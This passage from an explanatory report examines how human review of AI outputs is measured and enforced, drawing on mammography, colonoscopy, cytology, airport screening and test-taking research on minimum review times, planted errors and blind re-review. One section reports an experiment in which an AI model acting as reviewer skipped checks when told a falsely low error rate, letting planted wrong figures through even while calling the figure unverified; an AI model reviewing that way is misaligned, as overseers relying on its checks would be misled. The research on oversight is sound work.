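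That estimate treats an arbitration as taking five times as long as an ordinary reading, a ratio nobody measured in the study. The AI saved about 116,000 readings and added about 4,700 arbitrations, so it would still save reading time unless each arbitration took roughly 25 times as long as a reading.

The increase in arbitrations varies greatly with local rules. In the study by Warren and colleagues, one centre arbitrated only when the two readers disagreed, and its arbitrations rose by 142%, from 891 to 2,158. The other centre already arbitrated every proposed recall, and its arbitrations rose by 22%. At some centres radiographers do part of the ordinary reading but none of the arbitration, so the staff who save time may not be those who do the extra work.

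More arbitration might also make arbitrators quicker to dismiss a warning. They would have more than twice as many cases, and 93% of the 8,732 arbitrations concerned women without cancer. Warren and colleagues did not test for this effect, because the readers worked through their cases in batches of ten outside their normal hours.

### Older computer-aided detection

Radiologists had years of practice at dismissing computer marks before current AI systems arrived. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first computer-aided detection software for mammograms in 1998. By 2010, radiologists used such software for about 74% of American mammograms, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging*. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* reports that more than 92% of American facilities with digital mammography had it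 by 2016.

There was strong evidence by 2015 that computer-aided detection did not help in screening mammography. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and Buist, 2015) used data on more than 625,000 mammograms and 271 radiologists. The software improved no measure of accuracy, according to Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015).

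False marks are the likely reason. The older programs made one or two per case on average. At 1.5 per case, a radiologist who screened 1,000 women would see about 1,500 false marks and perhaps eight detectable cancers, or nearly 190 false marks for each cancer. Google's system in London made 0.12 false marks per healthy woman, or about 15 for each detectable cancer. The older results are therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of today's systems, but they are an early example of software that could find cancers on its own and still failed to improve its users' decisions.

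### Outcome trials and the human contribution

Randomised trials can show whether a screening programme works better with AI than without it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of MASAI, the Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% with standard double reading, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, and the interval cancer rate with AI support met the trial's criterion for being no worse than with standard double reading.

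The trial tested the AI's marks and its sorting of scans together, so the higher sensitivity could have come from the marks, the extra attention given to high-risk scans, or both. The radiologists may have corrected many of the AI's mistakes or very few. They may also have rejected many of its correct marks, as the readers in London did, and still found more cancers than the control group.

Measuring what the radiologists contribute would require a different comparison. A trial could let the AI's decision stand without human review for some scans, which would be hard to justify with current patients but is possible with old scans. It could also randomly vary what the second reader knows about the first reader, as the Strasbourg experiment did.

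## Whether a fixed minimum review time can work

A 30-second minimum per case would have counted most reviews of AI warnings in the Scottish screening study as inadequate, including three that led to cancer detections. There is still a serious argument for a minimum, because better measures of review are much harder to obtain.

### The case for a minimum

Most review software already records when a case opens and when the reviewer decides, so it is easy to check whether reviews meet a minimum time. An outside auditor can do this without knowing which outputs were wrong. The check also catches review times too short for anyone to have read the case, such as the disputed 1.2 seconds at Cigna.

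A minimum review time can also protect reviewers from employers who would rush them. If every case must get two minutes, an employer cannot demand more than 240 decisions in an eight-hour day. Without such a rule, a careful reviewer may look slow beside colleagues who approve everything. Employers have a reason to hurry reviewers when someone else suffers from the mistakes, such as a patient whose insurer wrongly refuses a claim.

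The minimum is hard to choose. One set of templates for complying with the EU AI Act flags reviewers who consistently take less than five seconds over decisions that need real analysis. Elsewhere, the same templates set the threshold at 60 seconds for all reviewers, and they suggest disabling the "accept" button for 15 to 60 seconds. They give no data for any of these figures, although they advise asking experts how long a typical case needs and adjusting for complexity. A 60-second rule would have flagged most of the German radiologists' readings of scans that had no alert.

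### How long it takes to find an error

A model from search theory shows why one number cannot suit every case. Lijo takes it from a 1946 report that the mathematician Bernard Koopman wrote for the US Navy. Suppose an output contains an error, and the reviewer has the same chance of noticing it in each second of looking. If finding it takes κ seconds on average, the chance of finding it within *V* seconds is:

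chance of finding the error = 1 − e^(−*V*/κ)

The value of κ depends on the case. A wrong date on a short form might take 10 seconds to find on average, while a wrong figure that the reviewer must compare with a long report might take five minutes. A 30-second minimum then has very different effects:

| Average time to find the error (κ) | Chance of finding it in 30 seconds | Time needed for a 95% chance |
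|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 95% | 30 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 39% | 3 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 9.5% | 15 minutes |

A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each case would meet a 30-second minimum but miss more than nine in ten of the hardest errors. Raising the minimum to 15 minutes would fix that, but reviewers would then spend most of their time waiting on forms they had already checked.

When review hours are limited, a minimum review time can reduce the number of errors reviewers find. Suppose a team has 100 hours to review 12,000 outputs, which allows 30 seconds for each. Half are simple, with a κ of 10 seconds and an error rate of 1%. The other half are complex, with a κ of 60 seconds and an error rate of 5%.

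| Time per output | Errors found in simple outputs (of 60) | Errors found in complex outputs (of 300) | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds for all | 57 | 118 | 175 |
| 10 seconds for simple, 50 for complex | 38 | 170 | 208 |

The second plan takes the same 100 hours and finds 33 more errors, but a 30-second minimum would forbid it.

### The best checking time

Lijo uses the same model to work out the break-even error rate mentioned earlier and the best checking time above it. As before, *R* is the repair time in minutes and *c* is the later cost of a missed error in minutes, while *q* is the AI's error rate. After *V* minutes of checking, the chance that the output contains an error the reviewer has not found is *q* × e^(−*V*/κ). In the next minute, the reviewer has roughly a 1/κ chance of finding such an error, and finding it saves *c* − *R* minutes. Another minute of checking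 is therefore worth about:

*q* × e^(−*V*/κ) × (*c* − *R*) / κ minutes

The reviewer should stop when this falls to one minute, since checking then costs as much as it saves. At that point, *q* × e^(−*V*/κ) equals κ/(*c* − *R*). This is the break-even rate, which Lijo writes as *q*†. Solving for *V* gives the best checking time:

*V* = κ × ln(*q* / *q*†)

If *q* is below *q*†, even the first minute of checking saves less than a minute on average, so the best checking time is zero. The table continues Lijo's earlier example, with κ at 5 minutes, *R* at 10, *c* at 600 and a break-even rate of about 0.85%.

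| AI error rate | Best checking time | Share of errors found | Errors left per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 5 |
| 1% | 50 seconds | 15% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 8.5 |

The task, the reviewer and the cost of a mistake are the same in every row, yet the best review time ranges from zero to almost 18 minutes. A minimum that suits an AI system at launch could therefore be far too long after an update. As the last column shows, until the AI's error rate falls below the break-even rate, a more accurate AI makes the work faster but leaves just as many errors in it, because the reviewer should respond by checking less.

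An organisation that wants to drop the check must first know that its system is good enough. Lijo calculates that 95% confidence in an error rate below 0.85% requires 352 audited outputs with no mistakes. The audited outputs must also come from the same kind of task.

The result depends on counting everyone's time. If a missed error wastes ten hours but the employer loses only one of them, the employer's break-even error rate is 10% instead of 0.85%. With an AI error rate of 5%, skipping the check would save the employer time, even though reviewers should spend almost nine minutes on each output when everyone's time is counted. A minimum review time imposed from outside could correct this, which is a better argument for having one than the belief that reviewers are lazy.

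### Too much trust in the AI

A reviewer who overestimates the AI's accuracy will stop too early. Suppose the true error rate is 30% but the reviewer believes it is 3%. With the figures above, the reviewer checks for 6.3 minutes instead of 17.8, and the share of outputs that still contain an error rises from 0.85% to 8.5%.

Suppose the reviewer underestimates the error rate by a factor of *m*, but the believed rate is still above the break-even rate. The reviewer then spends κ × ln(*m*) fewer minutes checking and misses *m* times as many errors. After subtracting the time saved, the loss is κ × (*m* − 1 − ln *m*) minutes per output. With *m* at 10 and κ at 5 minutes, measured time would fall by about 12 minutes, including slightly less time on repairs, but the net loss would be 33.5 minutes. If the reviewer instead overestimates the error rate tenfold, the net loss is only 7 minutes, so in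 this model it is safer to check for too long than too briefly.

Lijo tested the effect of over-trust with AI models as the reviewers instead of people. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked briefs that each contained nine financial figures about three companies. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The model could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so checking a whole brief took nine lookups. Lijo instructed it to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours.

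In the main test, 12 of 40 briefs (30%) contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the model the true rate, it made at least one lookup for every brief and no error got through. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it made no lookups for 29 of the 40 briefs and missed nine of the 12 errors, leaving a wrong figure in 22.5% of the final briefs.

The model's decision to skip the check made sense given what it had been told. Nine lookups would have taken 27 minutes, while a 3% chance of losing ten hours meant an average loss of 18 minutes. At the true rate of 30%, the average loss was 180 minutes. A warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified did not help much. In 26 of 40 reviews with that warning, the model described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing, and errors remained in 17.5% of the briefs.

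These results support the prediction that over-trust makes review faster and worse, at least for this model. They fit the formula for the best checking time less well, because when the model knew the true error rate, it almost always made either no lookups or all nine instead of checking a little more as the rate rose.

### Where the model fails for people

The *V* in the formula is time spent searching, but a minimum review time guarantees only that the case stays open that long. Even a real search can fail in ways the formula leaves out. Many of the medical students who opened the page about the harmful drug still missed the problem, and more time on that page might not have helped them. The AI reviewer in Lijo's test was more reliable, correcting the mistake in all 20 reviews in which it looked up a line that exposed it.

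The model also assumes that a reviewer's chance of finding an error stays the same throughout the search. If half the errors have a κ of 10 seconds and half have a κ of 300 seconds, reviewers find 52% of them in the first 30 seconds but only another 7% in the next 30. When Lijo tried other patterns of search, the logarithm formula no longer held, although over-trust never led to slower or better work. People may also tire or miss things more often when errors are rare, and Lijo's experiment was not designed to test for this.

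κ also varies between people. An expert who needs 30 seconds on average to find a certain error has a 63% chance of finding it within 30 seconds, compared with 39% for a colleague who needs 60. A minimum time based on the average reviewer could therefore flag mostly good reviewers, like the fast readers in the aneurysm experiment.

### Rapid guessing in educational tests

Test designers have worked on a similar problem for almost 30 years. A student who isn't trying may answer a question before reading it, especially if the result doesn't matter to them, which researchers call rapid guessing. If enough students do this, a chart of response times has two humps, one for the guesses and a later one for genuine attempts. Researchers look for a cut-off time between the two.

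The simplest method applies the same cut-off, often three seconds, to every question. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) compared several methods for a new physics test and chose a constant five seconds. A common rule then excludes a student only if more than 10% of their answers were faster than the cut-off.

Other methods set a cut-off for each question. *Changes in the Speed–Ability Relation Through Different Treatments of Rapid Guessing* describes one that uses 10% of the question's average response time, up to a maximum of 10 seconds. A question that takes 50 seconds on average would have a cut-off of 5 seconds. More elaborate methods also use the answers to find the response time at which people start to do better than chance.

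Rios and Deng (2021), in *Does the choice of response time threshold procedure substantially affect inferences*, combined 19 studies that had each tried at least two methods of setting a cut-off on the same data. In six of seven studies, cut-offs based on response times flagged a higher proportion of test-takers as rapid guessers than cut-offs set without looking at any data, such as a flat three seconds. The choice of method made almost no difference to the estimated difficulty of the questions or to average scores, although only two studies compared scores. Rios and Deng still advise against setting cut-offs without data when making decisions about individuals, because such cut-offs can miss people who were guessing.

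For review logs, this suggests that a crude cut-off may be good enough to compare departments or months, but not to clear or discipline an individual reviewer. Cut-offs based on the data also misclassify answers, because some guesses are slow and some genuine answers are quick. *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions* (Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which several methods misclassified 8.0% to 16.4% of answers. That experiment used only two-choice questions and inferred who was guessing from people's reaction times in another task. For comparison, the 2026 paper puts the average share of rapid guesses in low-stakes tests at 10%, so a method that never flagged anyone would misclassify about 10% of answers in such tests.

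Sometimes response times show no clear cut-off. *How Do Test Takers Interact With Simulation-Based Tasks* examined 11 questions and found no clear cut-off for nine of them. The other two had possible cut-offs of 6 and 8 seconds, which flagged only one person and eight people, respectively. On most of the questions, a fair share of the very quick answers were right.

A student who guesses on a test with four options per question will get about 25% right, so a low score exposes the guessing. But a reviewer who approves everything will score well if the AI is usually right. *Mutual Information as a Tool for Optimal Classification* (2026) criticises one of the accuracy-based methods for assuming that rapid answers are random, and a reviewer who always approves is an extreme case of answering non-randomly. To find a useful cut-off from accuracy, an organisation would need outputs that it knew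 to be wrong. It could then look for the review time below which reviewers reject those outputs no more often than correct ones.

### Making people wait

If people answer too quickly, the obvious remedy is to make them wait before they can continue. Persic-Beck, Goldhammer and Kroehne (2022), in *Disengaged response behavior when the response button is blocked*, studied a German test of job skills in which the "next" button did nothing for the first two seconds of each question. Of the 1,555 people in their data, some took the test to help them find work, and for the others it had no consequences.

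People clicked the button too early on 1,034 answers. They went back and worked on the question in only 86 of these cases (8%), and some of those first clicks were probably accidents. In the other 948, they moved on without doing anything more, on average about three seconds after the first blocked click. Two-thirds of these 948 answers were left blank. The average score across the 948 was no higher than 0.08, compared with 0.57 or more on questions where nobody had clicked early.

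The two-second delay was mainly meant to stop people from skipping questions by accident. A longer delay might give some people time to start reading, but it would also hold up anyone who could answer properly sooner. Persic-Beck and colleagues recommend that a lock last no longer than the shortest time needed to take in the question.

The lock was more useful for detecting guesses than for preventing them, because the software recorded every click made while the lock was on. Without that record, some guesses delayed by the lock would have passed a time cut-off and looked like genuine answers. An organisation that locks its "approve" button should therefore log early clicks, or it will lose the evidence of rushed approvals that its time log used to provide.

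### Six minutes for a colonoscopy

A minimum time has had a longer trial in medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel, then examines the lining while slowly withdrawing the camera. In screening, the doctor is looking for cancers and adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous. Experts had proposed six minutes as the shortest withdrawal that allows an adequate inspection.

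*Colonoscopic withdrawal times and adenoma detection during screening colonoscopy* (2006) tested that figure with 12 experienced doctors in one American practice, who performed 2,053 first-time screening examinations. When the doctors removed no growths, their average withdrawal times ranged from 3.1 to 16.8 minutes.

| Doctor's average withdrawal time | Patients with any growth found | Patients with an advanced growth found |
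|---|---|---|
| Less than 6 minutes | 11.8% | 2.6% |
| 6 minutes or more | 28.3% | 6.4% |

A study of 76,810 screening colonoscopies by 51 doctors in Minnesota linked slower withdrawal of the scope to fewer cancers. Patients whose doctors averaged less than six minutes for withdrawal were twice as likely to develop bowel cancer within five years, according to HealthDay's *Longer Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time May Cut Cancer Risk* (2015).

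Both studies compared doctors who chose their own pace. Careful doctors may take longer and also clean the lining better, look behind more folds and recognise flatter growths. If so, making a less careful doctor slow down would not produce the same benefit. The 2006 paper describes its study as preliminary for this kind of reason and says the implications for practice need further research.

One hospital then tested a minimum time by asking all 42 of its endoscopists to spend at least seven minutes withdrawing the colonoscope. *Effect of institution-wide policy of colonoscopy withdrawal time* (2008) reports the results from 23,910 colonoscopies. Among examinations in which the doctor treated nothing, the share that met the target rose from 65% to almost 100%. The number of polyps found per colonoscopy, initially 0.48, did not increase significantly for polyps of any size.

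By a rough calculation, the earlier study might have led the hospital to expect the overall detection rate to rise by about a quarter. If 35% of examinations had moved from the quick doctors' detection rate of 11.8% to the slower doctors' 28.3%, the overall rate would have risen from 22.5% to 28.3%. An increase of that size should have been easy to see in so many examinations. The comparison is imperfect because the two studies used different time limits and measures, and many of the examinations that missed the target may have missed it by only a few seconds.

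Other attempts had better results. The practice behind the 2006 study introduced an eight-minute minimum, or two minutes for each segment of the colon according to the medical news service NEJM Clinician. The doctors also followed a protocol for careful inspection. *Effect of a time-dependent colonoscopic withdrawal protocol on adenoma detection* reports that they found significantly more growths afterwards. *Targeting Withdrawal Time to 6 Minutes can Increase Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Hsieh, Tseng and Chou, 2009) reports that a single endoscopist detected more polyps when aiming for six minutes.

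The eight-minute rule came with instructions on how to use the time, so the improvement may have come from the technique, the time or both. Dividing the time between segments also makes it harder to comply by hurrying through most of the bowel and waiting at the end. The equivalent in AI review would be to require reviewers to open the source document and check certain facts, and to give them enough time to do it.

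The recommended withdrawal time has also changed. Becker's ASC, a trade news site, reports on a study of 7,996 colonoscopies in New Hampshire in which detection was highest among endoscopists with a median withdrawal time of nine minutes. Even after years of data on one fairly standard procedure, studies still support different figures. An organisation that sets a 60-second minimum for every kind of AI output has far less evidence for its choice.

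### One hundred slides a day

American laboratories limit speed differently. In cervical screening, specialists called cytotechnologists look through a microscope for abnormal cells. Federal rules let each one examine at most 100 slides in an eight-hour workday, according to *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload* (Gagnon, 2012). The laboratory's technical supervisor must also set a personal limit for each cytotechnologist based on performance, and review it every six months. Someone who works fewer hours gets a proportionally lower limit.

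One hundred slides in eight hours is an average of 4.8 minutes each. But the rule sets no minimum for an individual slide, so a cytotechnologist can spend two minutes on an easy one and ten on a difficult one. This avoids the main defect of a fixed minimum per case, and the limit still prevents an employer from setting an impossible quota, as long as managers do not treat it as the expected output. Faison, a scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), stresses in the presentation *Workload Issues for Computer-Aided Cytology Devices* (2012) that the limit is not a performance target.

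Computer-assisted screening made it harder to count slides toward a daily limit. Two approved devices photograph each slide and direct the cytotechnologist to the most suspicious areas, 22 with one device and 10 with the other. The cytotechnologist examines the whole slide only if any of those areas looks abnormal. Because most slides needed only the partial review, the original limits were 200 slides a day for the first device and 170 for the second.

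The 200-slide limit came from a trial that measured how many slides cytotechnologists examined per hour. The researchers left out data from cytotechnologists whose accuracy fell, took a rate between the 85th and 90th percentiles, and multiplied it by eight hours, with no allowance for breaks. The result was an upper limit for fast workers in good conditions.

It also assumed the mix of slides in the trial, where 22% needed a full examination. Faison calculates that if a full examination takes 4.8 minutes, the 44 full examinations in a 200-slide day take 211 minutes. That leaves 269 minutes for the quick check of all 200 slides, or about 1.35 minutes each. A slide that needs both therefore takes about 6.15 minutes. These times fit the second device's limit of 170 slides, which came from a separate trial with 31% full examinations.

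In a laboratory where half the slides need a full examination, 200 slides would take 750 minutes, or twelve and a half hours. Under the original labelling, a cytotechnologist could still have been within the limit. The FDA therefore made the manufacturers adopt weights, with a limit of 100 weighted slides a day:

| Type of review | Estimated time | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Selected areas only | 1.35 minutes | 0.5 slide |
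| Whole slide, without the device | 4.8 minutes | 1 slide |
| Selected areas, then the whole slide | 6.15 minutes | 1.5 slides |

The weights are simpler than the estimated times and slightly more conservative. For the trial's mix of slides, the new limit is about 139 a day instead of 200. It falls to 100 when half the slides need a full examination.

In CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, a pathologist explains that a slide counts as half if the reviewer looks at the areas a computer has selected and sees nothing abnormal, and that a full examination adds one more slide to the count. These weights reflect the difference between a quick look at selected areas and a full search. An organisation could weight AI review in the same way, counting a glance at a low-risk output as a fraction of a case and a comparison with the source file as a whole case. The weights would need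 to match the work the reviewer actually did.

Professionals still disagree about the right limit. CAP Today reports a recommendation that cytotechnologists average no more than 70 weighted slides a day. New York State has limited them to 80 cervical slides, but allowed up to 96 for experienced people with documented accuracy. In August 2026 it proposed raising the general limit to 100, according to the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026). Only hours spent examining slides count towards the state's limit, and the total includes work at every laboratory that employs the person.

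In *Automated Cytology Workload*, Gill (2012), an independent consultant, argued that almost any reduction in the workload limit would be an improvement but that "adjusting numbers alone is insufficient". The rules seem consistent with this, since they tie each person's limit to regular performance assessments. A daily cap can give cytotechnologists enough time to work carefully, but they may still overlook abnormal cells.

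### Floors and time bands for AI review

A minimum review time is most useful for identifying reviews that did not happen. The organisation can set it for each type of case, at a time too short for anyone to open the necessary documents and read the relevant part. It can check that the minimum is not too high by comparing it with the fastest times in which good reviewers have caught known errors. Any case reviewed in less than the minimum should go to another reviewer, whatever the reason for the short time. A case that took longer may or may not have been checked properly.

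Above the floor, time bands can help auditors decide which cases to recheck. The figures in this example are invented:

| Type of case | Floor | Usual range |
|---|---|---|
| One-page form | 5 seconds | 10 to 60 seconds |
| Four-page letter | 45 seconds | 2 to 6 minutes |
| Disputed claim with a medical file | 3 minutes | 10 to 40 minutes |

A 50-second review can be normal for a form, short enough for a letter that the letter should be rechecked, and too short for a claim. The normal range for each type of document should come from periods when reviewers had no quota and enough time. If everyone is already rushing, the range will be too low, and so will a cut-off set at 10% of the average. The ranges also need updating when the AI system or the screen design changes.

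Minimum review times can also be added up when a log records only batches. If a reviewer signs off 40 disputed claims and 300 forms, the minimum times total 145 minutes. If the reviewer worked for only 90 minutes, some of those cases had no real review, though it isn't possible to tell which ones from the log.

Once reviewers know the minimum, some will wait until it has passed and then approve the case. The German test-takers did much the same when the button was locked, and the colonoscopy policy raised compliance but did not increase polyp detection. If review times cluster just above the minimum whatever the type of case, reviewers may be doing this. An organisation could also use a log of reviews that just exceed a public minimum as proof that its oversight was meaningful, even if it was not. Keeping the minimum as an internal audit test avoids some of these problems, but a legal minimum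 would have to be public.

Another option is to give reviewers something to do while they wait, such as judging the case before they see the AI's answer. Kokje et al. (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, found that delaying the AI's advice and showing it selectively made people less likely to follow wrong advice but more likely to disregard correct advice. Such a delay could therefore raise both the catch rate and the false override rate, so whether it improves the review depends on how often the AI is wrong.

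## Testing reviewers with planted errors and blind re-review

An ordinary log doesn't show which outputs were wrong, so the same override rate is consistent with many different catch rates. To measure a reviewer's catch rate on the job, an organisation needs cases whose right answer it knows. It can plant errors, or have someone review a sample again afterwards to establish the right answers.

The oversight laws described earlier require neither planted errors nor blind re-review. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) compares two ways to check compliance with Article 14 of the AI Act. A checklist can confirm that overseers had training and that the system has a stop button. An empirical test would measure whether overseers notice wrong outputs and override them correctly, but it needs staff who know how to run experiments. The UK's Information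 Commissioner's Office suggests misleading test cases, which it calls "mystery shopping", but only as an option to consider in its audit toolkit, *Human review*.

### How to plant an error

The tester takes an independently verified output, keeps the correct version and changes one thing in a copy. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, recommends this method because it leaves no doubt about what the reviewer should have found. In a claims office, the change might be a date moved outside the policy period or a payment limit taken from the wrong plan. Planted errors are best based on mistakes the AI has actually made, and they should include omissions as well as false statements.

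The errors should also vary in difficulty. If they are all obvious, every reviewer will score well. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, describe such a test at an American teaching hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the routine work of 14 radiologists. A radiologist on the research team chose tumours of different types and levels of difficulty, including some that the original readers had missed a year or two before the diagnosis.

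The researchers disguised the test cases with fictitious names, birth dates and record numbers. Nearly half came with earlier mammograms, as real cases often do. None of the radiologists reported recognising a test case. The 50 healthy scans let the researchers measure false alarms and also meant a radiologist who suspected a test could not assume the scan contained cancer.

Planted errors must not reach anyone they could harm. The doctors who missed planted mistakes in AI-drafted messages were in an experiment, but in a working clinic an approved mistake could go straight to a patient. Evans and colleagues kept their test cases out of the official results, and a radiologist who tried to file a final abnormal report learned that the case was a test. In a claims office, the software would also have to stop approved test letters from going out and keep them out of the payment system and any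 data used to train the AI.

The tester then has to decide what to tell the reviewer. Immediate feedback corrects a misunderstanding quickly but reveals which case was the test. A monthly summary makes the test cases harder to identify.

A low score on planted errors doesn't show whether reviewers failed to look or could not have recognised the errors. *Known Good, Known Bad* suggests comparing reviewers' scores under neutral instructions with their scores when explicitly asked to audit. If reviewers catch 50% of planted errors in normal work and 95% of similar ones when asked to find a mistake, they have the necessary knowledge but don't always use it.

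### False threats in airport baggage

Airports have used planted errors for decades under the name threat image projection. Software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-rays of some passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it added one. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the false image; otherwise, staff search the bag.

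Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million of these events from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They also had results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their bags. Screeners who found more of the false images did better in the covert tests. For each standard deviation increase in the false-image score, the odds of passing a covert test were nearly 1.5 times as high. For a screener with an average pass rate of 79%, that would be a rise to about 85%.

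The false images were easier to find than the real items, so a screener who finds 90% of them will probably find a smaller share of real threats. An earlier study at an international airport found that screeners considered about a third of such images unrealistic. The scores are therefore better for comparing screeners with each other, or tracking them over time, than for estimating how many real threats they miss.

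Screeners may also learn to recognize the images. The airport had two libraries of about 1,000 images each and replaced at least 10% a year. A screener who saw the average number of false images over all four years would have seen about 2,760, which must have included many repeats. The average score rose during the study, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had got better at finding threats or more familiar with the images. They advise replacing easy images when the average score approaches 90%.

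The system also gave no usable false override rate, because it counted rejected bags only in total and screeners had rejected many of them for ordinary reasons such as oversized liquids. Airports can measure false alarms by inserting complete images of prepared bags, some with threats and some without, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms.

### Why people miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

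Evans and colleagues found a similar difference among radiologists. The planted cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%, and the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 planted cancers (30%). Months later, six of them read all 100 test cases in one laboratory session and missed an average of 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in routine work were found by all six. The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers, but the researchers argue that radiologists would, if anything, be more motivated when they believed the patients were real.

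A test in which half the cases contain an error can therefore make reviewers look more vigilant than they are. The laboratory session alone would have put these radiologists' catch rate at 88%, compared with 70% in routine work.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not change reliably. The effect was no smaller among professionals. The estimated average effect may be too high, because small studies reported larger effects and many eligible experiments lacked usable data.

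A stricter threshold seems to explain only part of the higher miss rate in the hospital. The radiologists raised false alarms on 20% of the healthy test scans in routine work and 27% in the laboratory. In the signal detection model, a threshold change of that size would have raised the miss rate from 12% in the laboratory to only about 17% in routine work, but the actual rate was 30%. The radiologists may also have searched less thoroughly in routine work, although the 17% estimate is rough because there were so few scans.

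Planted errors might also improve reviewers' performance if they make mistakes seem more common. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search screens of letters for a T or an O. In one experiment, adding planted targets raised the share of ordinary targets they found from 68% to 76%. But in another, students got no better at finding a letter that was never planted. So if a claims office plants only wrong dates, its reviewers may get better at finding wrong dates but not other errors.

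Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, had less success with simulated tumours. They planted enough targets to raise the share of images containing one from 4% to 44%. Participants found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and the method did not convincingly improve on having two people read each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including making people respond more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but they also increased false alarms.

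Organisations should plant errors at a low, steady rate. If 1% of outputs contain a real error and the tester plants errors in another 1%, reviewers will work as though 2% are wrong. Their score on the planted errors is a fair estimate of their vigilance while the planting continues, but it may be too high once it stops. Most research on how error rates affect vigilance involves searching images, so the effect may be larger or smaller when people check written documents.

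Feedback can also affect vigilance. Caruso and colleagues found a larger low-prevalence effect in experiments that gave people feedback after every case. When errors are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Giving feedback only on planted errors avoids this.

### Reviewing a sample again

In blind re-review, a second person judges a sample of finished cases without knowing what the first person decided. For AI review, the second person should not see the AI's answer either, since it could mislead both of them. This method measures how well reviewers handle real errors rather than planted ones.

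American cervical screening laboratories must re-examine at least 10% of the cases their staff judge negative. They choose cases at random and include some from women at higher risk. Federal guidance says the first screeners should not know which slides the laboratory will check. But the person who rescreens a slide knows a colleague has already called it negative, so the check is only partly blind.

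A Polish audit mixed suspect slides with others so that the experts could not assume a slide came from a woman with cancer. *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* describes how researchers identified 613 slides that laboratories had called negative before the women were diagnosed with cancer, and selected another 1,226 at random. Laboratories supplied only some of the slides, and the final analysis covered 374 suspect ones and 866 others. Such precautions matter because hindsight changes judgements. Evans and colleagues cite estimates of missed breast cancers that range from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the experts knew about the later diagnosis.

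Checking a random 10% of cases can find only about 10% of the errors, however careful the second reviewer is. A quick check of every case will find more if it catches more than one error in ten. British cervical screening chose the quick check. Castanon (2020), in *Technological advances*, reports that experts recommended a 60-second check of every negative or inadequate slide because studies had found it as good at preventing missed abnormalities as a full check of 10% of slides. At least two Welsh laboratories tested the quick check by planting known positive slides.

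A quick check can also come before the full review. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* describes a Montreal laboratory where a colleague spent 45 to 90 seconds on each of 51,792 smears before the screener examined it fully. The laboratory used the results to estimate each screener's sensitivity. This method requires no invented cases, but the estimate is probably too high because it leaves out abnormalities that both people miss.

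### Recording the reviewer's judgement first

The reviewer can also record a decision before seeing the AI's answer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends this because it reduces the AI's influence on the reviewer and leaves a record for auditors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which people judged criminal defendants' files with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and those who saw it tended to stay close to it.

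The record is most useful when the case contains a planted error. If the reviewer first reaches the right decision and then approves the AI's wrong one, the AI has probably swayed them. If the reviewer's own decision was also wrong, they may lack the necessary knowledge or may not have read the case. Without a known right answer, a change of mind could mean that the reviewer accepted good advice or gave in to bad advice.

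Having reviewers judge every case before seeing the AI's answer would use up much of the time the AI saves, so an organisation might ask for this on a random 5% of cases. Reviewers may work harder on those cases than on the rest, and some will enter a hasty guess just to see the AI's answer.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a reviewer catches 27 of 30 planted errors, or 90%. The 95% interval for the true catch rate runs from about 73% to 98%, so the reviewer might be missing one error in 50 or more than one in four. The interval narrows slowly as the test grows:

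| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 55% to almost 100% |
| 30 | 27 | 73% to 98% |
| 100 | 90 | 82% to 95% |
| 300 | 270 | 86% to 93% |

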